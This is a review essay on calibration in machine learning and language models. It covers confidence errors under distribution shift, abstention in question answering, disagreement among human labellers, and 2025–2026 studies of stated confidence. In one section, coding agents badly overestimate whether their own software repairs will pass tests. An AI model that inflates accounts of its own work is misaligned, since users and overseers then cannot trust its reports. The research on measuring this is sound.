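Chance variation can distort comparisons of this kind because it contributes to ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, the number right will usually differ from 80 by a few, and the gap between confidence and accuracy will average about 0.03. At a confidence of 0.98, the average gap is about 0.01. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance gaps add up instead of canceling, and they make the more accurate model look better calibrated. For one family of models, Minderer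 and colleagues could make accuracy and calibration appear to rise together or to conflict just by changing the number of bands.

When calibration and accuracy conflict, accuracy may matter more. Minderer and colleagues ran a simulation with a penalty for errors and a smaller one for abstaining. They compared a model whose error rate was 8 percentage points lower with one whose expected calibration error was 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

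### What later work has changed

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that long training harms calibration, including in newer architectures. In a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and the open language model Llama3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) reached its minimum early in training or fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little.

They also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on three other sets. The last column gives the ECE of a copy fine-tuned on the test set's own training questions.

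| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after fine-tuning on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 0.067 | 0.064 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 0.183 | 0.172 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 0.254 | – |

Moving to new data did little harm to the accuracy of the model's confidence on SciQ, where the model answered as accurately as on familiar data. Most of its overconfidence on ARC-Challenge was not due to distribution shift, since a model fine-tuned on those harder questions is nearly as overconfident about them (last column).

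If the model was overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 0.99 on ARC-Easy and 0.97 on CommonsenseQA. Its confidence therefore barely changed with the difficulty of the questions, while its accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The method that Xie and colleagues propose, which keeps the final model close to its early predictions, halves the ECE on CommonsenseQA, but only to 0.125.

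### A question-answering system outside its training set

Kamath and colleagues studied a system whose confidence scores were accurate, or slightly too low, on familiar questions. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pre-trained language model, on SQuAD, a collection of questions that people wrote about short Wikipedia passages. The system answers by picking a span of words from the passage, and its confidence score is the softmax probability of that span.

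The out-of-domain data came from five other collections. NewsQA uses long news articles. TriviaQA and SearchQA pair trivia or quiz-show questions with snippets from the web. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and Natural Questions is another set in the same format. According to the answer key, every question had an answer in its passage. The system got 81% right on SQuAD, between 40% and 48% on four of the other collections, and 18% on SearchQA.

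At a score of 0.6, the system was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere, so it was underconfident on familiar questions and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. If half the answers at that score came from each group, about 62% of them would be right, and a developer who checked calibration on the mixture would find almost no error.

The scores were lower on average for unfamiliar questions, as one would hope, but they did not fall far enough. A small invented example shows how this can happen. A model chooses between "yes" and "no" using one clue, x. In the familiar data, x averages +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", with a standard deviation of 1. The model has learned the correct rule:

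probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

On the familiar data, the model is right 84% of the time, and its average confidence is 0.84. In the new data, the clue is weaker and averages only +0.25 or −0.25. Strong clues are rarer, so average confidence falls to 0.78, but accuracy falls further, to 60%. The correct rule for the new data would multiply the clue by 0.5 instead of 2, so a clue of x = 1 should get a score of 0.62, but the model still gives it 0.88.

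The score fell because it depends on the clue, but it stayed too high because it also depends on how strongly the clue indicated the answer in the old data. Temperature scaling with T = 4 would correct this model exactly, but finding that value would require labeled examples from the new data. If old and new questions arrived together, no single temperature would work for both.

### How many questions the system could answer

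Kamath and colleagues then let the system abstain, using either its own probabilities or the scores of a calibrator that predicts whether an answer is right. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of the other collections, and measured how many it could answer with 80% or 90% accuracy. One version of the calibrator was trained on SQuAD alone. Another was also trained on 2,000 questions from a different outside collection from the one in the test. The figures are averages over all 20 pairs of outside collections.

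| Score used to decide when to abstain | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Its own probability, after training on the 2,000 outside questions too | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the outside questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

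The last row is an upper limit. The system was right on about 59.9% of the mixed questions. With a perfect ranking, it would answer all of those, then add wrong answers until they made up a fifth of the total, so it would answer 59.9 / 0.8 = 74.9% of the questions. The best calibrator in the table closed about 30% of the gap between the system's own probabilities and that limit. More than two thirds of its gain required no outside data.

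The calibrator helped by letting the system answer more familiar questions, not by making it refuse more unfamiliar ones. At 80% accuracy, the averages that Kamath and colleagues report imply that the system answered about 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the outside ones using its own probabilities, and about 76% and 36% using the best calibrator in the table. When unfamiliar questions have inflated scores, the threshold for answering must be high to keep out errors, which also excludes many familiar questions that the system would have got right. Better scores for the unfamiliar questions allow a lower threshold.

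Removing passage length, one of the calibrator's most useful features, reduced coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, but passage length also differs between collections, so the calibrator may partly have learned to recognize where a question came from. Length would not distinguish SQuAD from a new source with passages about as long. Similarity between the outside collections also mattered. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped each other most, and no collection helped much with HotpotQA.

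Recognizing a question's source is not enough to decide when to answer, however. When the researchers trained a detector to tell SQuAD questions from outside ones and used its output as the confidence score, coverage at 80% accuracy was only 37.9%, because a system that declines unfamiliar questions gives up many right answers. The calibrator also did not pick out questions whose passage contained no answer. It scored 54.0% on a version of SQuAD with such questions, compared with 48.9% for a rule that always gives the more common verdict.

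Averaging the probabilities from 30 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, reached 57.5% coverage, slightly better than the calibrator. A calibrator that used these averages reached 60.0%. Both methods took 30 times as much computation.

The calibrator's advantage almost disappeared when all the test questions came from SQuAD or all came from a single outside collection. The system's own confidence scores then ranked its answers about as well, even if the scores were too high. A developer who can get labeled examples from the actual new source would do better to train the question-answering system on them than to train the calibrator on them. The error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 16.4% with the first approach and 17.9% with the second.

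### A one-word question and a wrong city

Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested a more extreme change than switching to real questions from another collection. They removed words from a question one at a time, always choosing the word that seemed to matter least, for as long as the system's answer stayed the same. Often only one or two words were left. In one SQuAD example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the system's confidence in its answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

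A person who saw only the word "did" would not know what to look for in the passage, so the system's score evidently did not depend on receiving a meaningful question. But the procedure searches for such cases, since it keeps only shortened questions that preserve the answer. It shows that they exist but provides little evidence of how often a user would encounter one.

IBM's question-answering system Watson is a better-known case, but often a poor example of overconfidence. In 2011 it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two human champions. The last clue of one game, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto.

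Watson had a separate stage for checking proposed answers, as Kamath and colleagues mention, and its confidence in Toronto was reportedly low. It answered anyway because the final round requires every player to answer. A system that cannot abstain can give an absurd answer even when its confidence score is accurate. Players bet after they see the category but before they see the clue, so Watson's small bet of $947 is not evidence of low confidence in Toronto.

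### Whether the answer key is at fault

Accurate confidence scores can look overconfident when the answer key marks correct answers wrong. Kamath and colleagues gave credit only when the system's span matched an accepted answer exactly, so "the city of Paris" would count as an error if the key listed only "Paris".

To check how often this happened, they read a random sample of 100 from the calibrator's 1,000 most confident errors on TriviaQA. In 62 of them, the answer was a valid alternative or differed only slightly from the span in the answer key. On HotpotQA, the same was true of 34 out of 100.

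Rates like these could explain much of the gap between score and measured accuracy. Of 100 outside answers with a score of 0.6, about 45 are marked right under the answer key and 55 wrong. If 15 of those 55 (27%) were in fact acceptable, the score would be accurate. Both samples exceed that rate, but they come from the most confident errors, where acceptable answers are probably most common, and they concern the calibrator's scores, not the system's own probabilities. Even so, 45% should not be taken as the system's true accuracy at that score.

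The difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions is harder to explain by acceptable answers being marked wrong. For the outside answers to match SQuAD's 80%, 35 of their 55 apparent errors (64%) would have to be acceptable, and none of SQuAD's own apparent errors could be. This difference spoils the ranking when the two kinds of question are mixed.

The system looked underconfident on SQuAD because SQuAD's answer key accepts several answers to a question in testing but gives only one in training. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer in testing as well, the confidence scores were well calibrated on SQuAD but still too high on the other collections. Stricter answer keys therefore cannot fully explain why calibration was worse on those collections, although trivia and news passages may contain more acceptable alternatives than SQuAD's do.

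Scoring against an answer key can also make a system look better than it is. For each collection, Kamath and colleagues read 100 cases in which the calibrator gave a low score to an answer that matched the key. On TriviaQA, a quarter of the passages did not contain enough evidence to support the answer. In 65 of the HotpotQA cases, the right answer was the only plausible span in the passage, so the system could have found it without combining any facts. The low scores were reasonable in these cases, and the answers marked correct may have been guesses.

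Overconfidence persists on multiple-choice tests, which avoid disputes over wording. Llama3-8B's answers disagreed with the answer key on 28% of the CommonsenseQA questions. If the key were wrong and the model right on half of those questions, which is a generous assumption, the model's accuracy would be 86%. Its average confidence was about 97%, so it would still be overconfident by about 11 percentage points.

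### When people disagree about the answer

When people disagree about the answer to a question, scoring a model against a key with only one answer hides overconfidence. Suppose 100 people judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and 55 say that it does. A typical answer key would list "contradiction". A model that gives this answer a score of 0.99 is right according to the key, and if it did the same on a thousand such questions, it would appear almost perfectly calibrated. But if the score is meant as the probability that a reader would agree, it is too high by 0.44.

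Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the effect on two datasets in which many people judged each item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each photograph. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments for each pair of sentences on whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each model, Dogah chose one temperature using ordinary single labels and another using the spread of human judgments.

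The second temperature was higher than the first in all nine comparisons, so scores fitted to single labels were too extreme. It was about 1.3 times the first for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times for sentence pairs. The average effect on a version of the Brier score that compares whole distributions was 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs. People seldom disagree about whether a picture shows a cat or a truck, so a single label loses little information.

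The figure for sentences probably overstates the effect of disagreement. Dogah fitted the first temperature to ordinary sentence pairs and the second to ChaosNLI, whose pairs are unusually ambiguous, so the data changed along with the labels. On the half of ChaosNLI from the MNLI dataset, the second temperature also reduced the ECE measured against the majority answer, from 0.24 to 0.04 for the smallest model, which suggests that the change in data mattered. If disagreement were the only problem, the first temperature should already have done well by that measure. The models were also small, with at most 340 million parameters, and on the MNLI half they were right only 50 to 53% of the time.

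In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compared the spread of human judgments with several measures of model uncertainty, such as how evenly a model divided its probability among the labels and how often different models disagreed. Across 29 models and three datasets, including ChaosNLI, model uncertainty tended to rise with human disagreement, but the correlations were fairly low, and more disagreement among people did not always go with more uncertainty in the models. A model's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for asking several people, and high confidence does not mean that they would agree.

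## How well do current language models judge their own answers and their own work?

Language models from 2024 and 2025 tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found this pattern in a test of 11 models. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. Developers market five of the models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The study groups the other six as chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

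On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and got 79% of the questions right. The study's separate results for each model imply lower figures, about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the gap is 9 points either way. The gap varies widely across the six question sets. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
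|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging an answer that the researchers supplied | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |

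In HaluEval, about half the supplied answers were false, and the prompt presented each answer as the model's own. A model that identified every false answer would have an average confidence of 52%. The average was 54% for o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The same questions can be hard for one model and easy for another. On the 86 logic puzzles, four models got at least 95% right and stated an average confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right and stated an average confidence of 78%, so they were overconfident by 41 points.

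Not every model was generally overconfident. On SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, o3's stated confidence was 15 to 22 points below its accuracy.

### A test with known probabilities

On most tests an answer is simply right or wrong, so researchers can check confidence only over groups of answers. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval so that every answer has a known probability of being right. A question gives an American's sex and an age that he or she has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from US government life tables, which list the risk of death at each age. For a guess k and a margin of r years,

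P(guess is within r years) = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

where S(i) is the probability of surviving to age i and q(i) is the probability that someone who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. Suppose a person has reached 90, and a fifth of the people at each age from then on die before the next birthday. A guess of 91 with a margin of one year covers deaths at 90, 91 and 92, so its probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.2, or 0.49.

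The models' guesses were good. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the reasoning models' guesses and 52.8% for the chat models'. The models' stated confidence was less accurate. They were overconfident with a margin of one year, stating an average of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%, and underconfident with a margin of 20 years, stating 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

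Reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for chat models. Their overconfidence also rose more slowly with difficulty, with an average slope of 0.17 compared with 0.73 for chat models. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it stated about the same confidence whether the margin was one year or 20.

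Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables, which are public. An automated check found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. It found almost none for the two Claude reasoning models, whose ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than any chat model's, so memorization doesn't explain the whole advantage. But the uncertainty in LifeEval is about the world and is evident from the question, so a model might handle it well and still fail to recognize gaps in its own knowledge.

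### Is the problem difficulty or unfamiliarity?

Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It offers a rival explanation for much of the evidence on distribution shift. Suppose that confidence follows accuracy, but only part of the way:

stated confidence = a + b × accuracy, with b between 0 and 1

overconfidence = a − (1 − b) × accuracy

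The LifeEval averages for the smallest and largest margins fit confidence = a + b × accuracy, with a = 0.29 and b = 0.56. This implies that models are overconfident when accuracy is below about 66% and underconfident when it is above, and that overconfidence grows as accuracy falls, whatever the cause. New data usually lower accuracy, so models would be overconfident on them even if unfamiliarity itself had no effect.

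However, difficulty alone doesn't determine overconfidence. At BoolQ's 82% accuracy, the same formula predicts that the models would be underconfident by 7 points, but they were overconfident by 10.

A system can be perfectly calibrated overall even if its confidence barely changes with difficulty. Suppose half of its questions are easy and half are hard, and it answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. If it can't tell them apart and gives every answer 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on the full set, but overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 points on the easy ones. A researcher who tested it only on hard questions would call it overconfident.

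Unfamiliar test sets are often harder too, so it can be unclear whether overconfidence on them comes from unfamiliarity or difficulty. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state accurate confidence, then tested them on three other sets. The most extreme shift was to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where every method got only about 5% right. An average confidence of 30% would be 25 points too high on that set. The same doubt applies to the BERT system that Kamath and colleagues studied, which got 81% right on familiar questions and at most 48% on the others.

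To separate the two explanations, researchers would need familiar and unfamiliar questions at several levels of difficulty, so that they could compare confidence at equal accuracy. If only difficulty matters, a model that gets 60% of both kinds right will be equally confident on both. If unfamiliarity itself adds to overconfidence, the model will be more confident on the unfamiliar questions. This comparison is difficult with commercial models because outsiders seldom know what was in the training data.

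The fine-tuning experiment by Xie and colleagues comes close to this design on a small scale. Llama3-8B was nearly as overconfident on a hard set of questions after training on that set as after training on an easier one, so difficulty mattered much more than unfamiliarity. But both sets contained multiple-choice science questions, so the shift was mild. It is unclear whether anyone has made the full comparison with current models.

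Other experiments suggest that models can also be overconfident because an answer is familiar, not just because their confidence changes too little with a question's difficulty. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that when a model only weakly associates a question with its right answer, it tends to give a better-known wrong answer with high confidence.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words that did not change the solution. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, yet the models' difficulty ratings fell on average when they should have risen. The models rated difficulty, not their confidence, and the result comes from a single preprint. Their answers were about as stable over five repetitions with the passage as without it, so measuring agreement between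 answers would probably have done little to reveal the drop in accuracy.

Good calibration is possible even on hard questions. In *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), each question is a series of gradually easier clues to the same answer. In live contests, people were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated.

### Models released in 2026

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that gives calibration figures for newer models. Scale AI, which runs its leaderboard, compares each model's stated confidence with its accuracy and reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

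RMS error = √[ Σₘ (nₘ / n) × (acc(m) − conf(m))² ]

Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE calculated from the same bands. Accuracy plus the RMS error is therefore an upper limit on a model's average confidence. The first two columns of figures come from the leaderboard for February 18, 2026, and the last is their sum.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
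|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro (2025) | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |

If a model's gap is about the same in every band, its average confidence is close to the limit in the last column. In that case, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a smaller error than Llama 4 Maverick only because it is right more often, not because it is less confident. Gemini has a larger error than Claude Opus 4.6 even though it is more accurate, so difficulty doesn't explain all the differences between models.

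Models look more overconfident on this test than they are in ordinary use, because its makers chose questions that leading models of the time had failed. Its answer key also contains mistakes. A 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. But if Claude Opus 4.6 really stated an average confidence of 80%, mistakes in the key could explain all of its overconfidence only if 46% of its answers were right but marked wrong.

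Calibration on this test had begun to improve before 2026. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found significantly lower calibration errors for those two models than for their predecessors. The figures in the table may not apply to the stronger models released since February 2026.

### What later training does to calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks approve. The two stages reward different probabilities. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that A is right 70% of the time in cases like this one. If q is the probability the model gives to A, its average penalty in pretraining is

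−0.7 × log q − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, the calibrated value. In later training, the model might instead earn 1 point for producing the right answer and nothing for the wrong one. Its average reward is then

0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q

This is highest at q = 1, so a model that learned to maximize it perfectly would give A a token probability of 1 and still be wrong 30% of the time.

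In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(IK), the probability that "I know", and showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that later training made its calibration worse.

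Later work has found the same problem in stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, harmed calibration in tests of six openly available models. The models' confidence in an answer was also up to 26% higher when the conversation presented it as their own rather than the user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration without retraining, so part of the overconfidence depends on how the conversation labels the answer. HaluEval's prompt, which attributes every answer to the model, may have raised confidence for this reason.

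Training for accuracy alone doesn't eliminate overconfidence. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found severe overconfidence both in instruction-tuned models and in models trained with rewards only for correct answers. One small model correctly answered 13.8% of a set of mathematics questions and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.77. If it was overconfident in every confidence band, its average stated confidence was about 91%.

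Reasoning models were well calibrated on LifeEval, which may seem to conflict with these results because developers typically train such models with rewards for correct answers. One difference is that the difficulty of a LifeEval question is clear from its wording, since a margin of one year is harder to meet than one of 20. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), instruction-tuned models answered scientific questions that give no such clue. They mostly stated one of a few high confidence scores, which had no correlation with accuracy. Rewards can also teach a model to state accurate confidence if they depend on the stated confidence as well as the answer.

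### Token probability and stated confidence

Token probability and stated confidence are usually both too high, but token probability is often better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the two on 2,487 questions in the style of a US medical exam. Every model's median stated confidence was between 90% and 100% for both right and wrong answers, and stated confidence varied little. Median token probabilities were between 93% and 100%, but the individual probabilities varied more. When an answer was wrong, the model had often divided its probability among several options.

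Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o on their own multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, where it got 63.7% right. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but they were badly calibrated. Calibrating them took temperature scaling with T = 4.1, which would lower a raw probability of 0.98 to 0.72 on a question with two options. When the researchers asked the four models in their main analysis to rate their confidence in words, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did.

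GPT-4o did not make full use of this information. When a new prompt warned that some questions might have no right answer and allowed the model to decline, GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69%. If the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.90 implies that declining the 57% of questions whose answers had the lowest token probability would have raised accuracy above 90%.

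Michael and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two kinds of score, and in the other direction. For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. But their prompts asked the models to reason before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is very likely to come next, however poor the reasoning was. Token probability is therefore more informative when the model answers directly.

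### Self-assessment after a task

People can often correct an inflated estimate after they have tried a task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and chatbots judge their own accuracy, using free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini (earlier called Bard) and two Claude models. In the first study, 502 people and two chatbots predicted the results of American football games. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would get 67.1% right and got 66.4%, so it was well calibrated. Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%, although the gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People were slightly underconfident, as they estimated 58.7% and got 60.6%.

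The chatbots did worse on a drawing game like Pictionary. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about its own researchers' work, reports that Gemini predicted it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches on average. It identified 0.93 and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did. Across the studies, people tended to lower their estimates after a task and the chatbots did not. The data collection took two years and the chatbots are now old, so Gemini's result on the drawing game is weak evidence about current models.

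### Coding agents that predict their own success

Coding agents are language models that read files, edit programs and run commands to complete a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents could predict their own success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software repairs. The average repair changes 107 lines in about four files. One agent wrote each repair, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the repair would pass the tests. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

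After seeing the finished repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success on 73% of the tasks on average, but the actual rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. The researchers also asked for estimates before the work began and after an explicit search for bugs in the finished repair.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
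|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence before the work (points) | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overconfidence after the work | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Overconfidence after a search for bugs | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information then. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts from how hard the task is. However, each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the 95% intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. None of the before-and-after differences is statistically significant, and several of the scores may be no better than chance.

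The estimates were also worse than always giving the model's average success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex solves 35% of such tasks, so an estimate of 0.35 every time would have a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23. The model's own estimates scored between 0.31 and 0.40 in the three conditions. The same method would score 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5, also better than any of those models' own estimates in the table.

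The agents lowered their estimates of success as they worked, but not because they had noticed which attempts were failing. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% when an attempt was a quarter done to 17% when it was three quarters done, which was below its actual success rate. For all three models, average confidence in attempts that would succeed stayed within about 5 percentage points of average confidence in attempts that would fail.

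Searching for bugs made some confidence estimates more accurate. One repair added a single line to a library catalog's search settings, and an ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success. An agent told to look for problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the repair a 25% chance. It failed. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the search lowered confidence more on failed repairs than on successful ones, though the differences were not statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by 0.11 on successes and 0.12 on failures, which reduced the model's average overconfidence but did not help separate successes from failures. Simply rescaling this model's ordinary estimates reduced its ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But those estimates separated successes from failures so poorly that the rescaled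 scores would be little more informative than giving every repair a 0.35 chance.

A second opinion from another model offered little protection against overconfidence. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favoritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both gave higher estimates to GPT's repairs than to Gemini's.

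The coding-agent study doesn't show that any assumption about the data was false. The tasks were hard, and hard tasks can produce this much overconfidence even when the data are not unusual. On logic puzzles from the law-school test, a long-established kind of question, the seven weaker models in the study by Michael and colleagues got 37% right and were overconfident by 41 points. The coding agents succeeded on 22% to 35% of their tasks and were overconfident by 34 to 55 points when they judged their work afterward. To find out whether unfamiliar code added to the overconfidence, researchers would have to test the same agents on code they had trained on and on new code, using tasks with equal success rates.

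## How confident are language models when a question has no right answer?

If a question has no right answer, any answer a model gives is wrong, so any confidence in it is overconfidence. Researchers can easily make such questions by deleting the right option from a multiple-choice question and letting the model decline to answer. For example, a model that knows a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy should decline when asked which vitamin deficiency causes it if the only options are vitamins A, D and K.

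When researchers remove the right option from a multiple-choice question, a model's probabilities for the remaining options still sum to 1, so they can't show directly that none of the options fits. The calibrator that Kamath and colleagues trained couldn't identify questions without an answer either. Researchers can ask the same question with the right option included to check whether the model can answer it correctly.

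### Confidence after the right option is gone

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The models answered each question twice, first intact and then with the right option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and stated their confidence each time. The last column shows the share of all 500 questions on which a model chose a wrong option with a confidence above 0.8.

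| Model | Accuracy, intact | Confidence, intact | Declined after removal | Confidence after removal | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.81 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.91 | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 0.90 | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 0.91 | 15.6% | 0.97 | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 0.99 | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% |

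GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 81% of the questions, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5's confidence fell further when the right option was missing, and only 23% of its wrong choices had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. Software that acted on every answer above 0.8 would have made less than half as many mistakes with GPT-5, although a study that counted only wrong choices would have ranked GPT-4o higher.

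GPT-5's confidence was still much too high when the right option was missing, even though it was almost perfectly calibrated on the intact questions. Its average confidence of 0.69 also includes the questions it declined. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.60 and its overconfidence was 0.50, and the two can differ only if it was underconfident in some confidence bands. This is most likely because it gave low scores to some of its abstentions, in which case its average confidence in the wrong choices alone was higher than 0.69.

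The figures for Llama 3 8B contain an error, because the reported share of confident wrong choices (82.8%) is larger than that of all wrong choices (79.8%). The model's stated confidence differed sharply from its token probabilities. The option it chose had an average probability of 0.28, barely above the 0.25 that an even split among four options would give. The results for intact questions do not include token probabilities, so it is unclear whether the missing answer caused this uncertainty. GPT-4o's token probabilities averaged 0.88, which did not indicate similar uncertainty.

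The wording of the substitute option, "Insufficient information", probably made the models look worse. A student who knows that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy has enough information to answer even when that answer isn't listed, so a model could reject the option because it is false.

In another part of the experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the right answer among the options and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Even the strongest warning lowered average confidence by at most about 4 points. The questions were unchanged and accuracy stayed about the same, so there was little reason for confidence to fall, though they count the small drop as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

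### A warning and a penalty

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and deleted the correct option. They explicitly told models to abstain if no option was correct, and offered 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. All nine models still chose invalid options, at rates ranging from 9.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52.2% for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. The rate was 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

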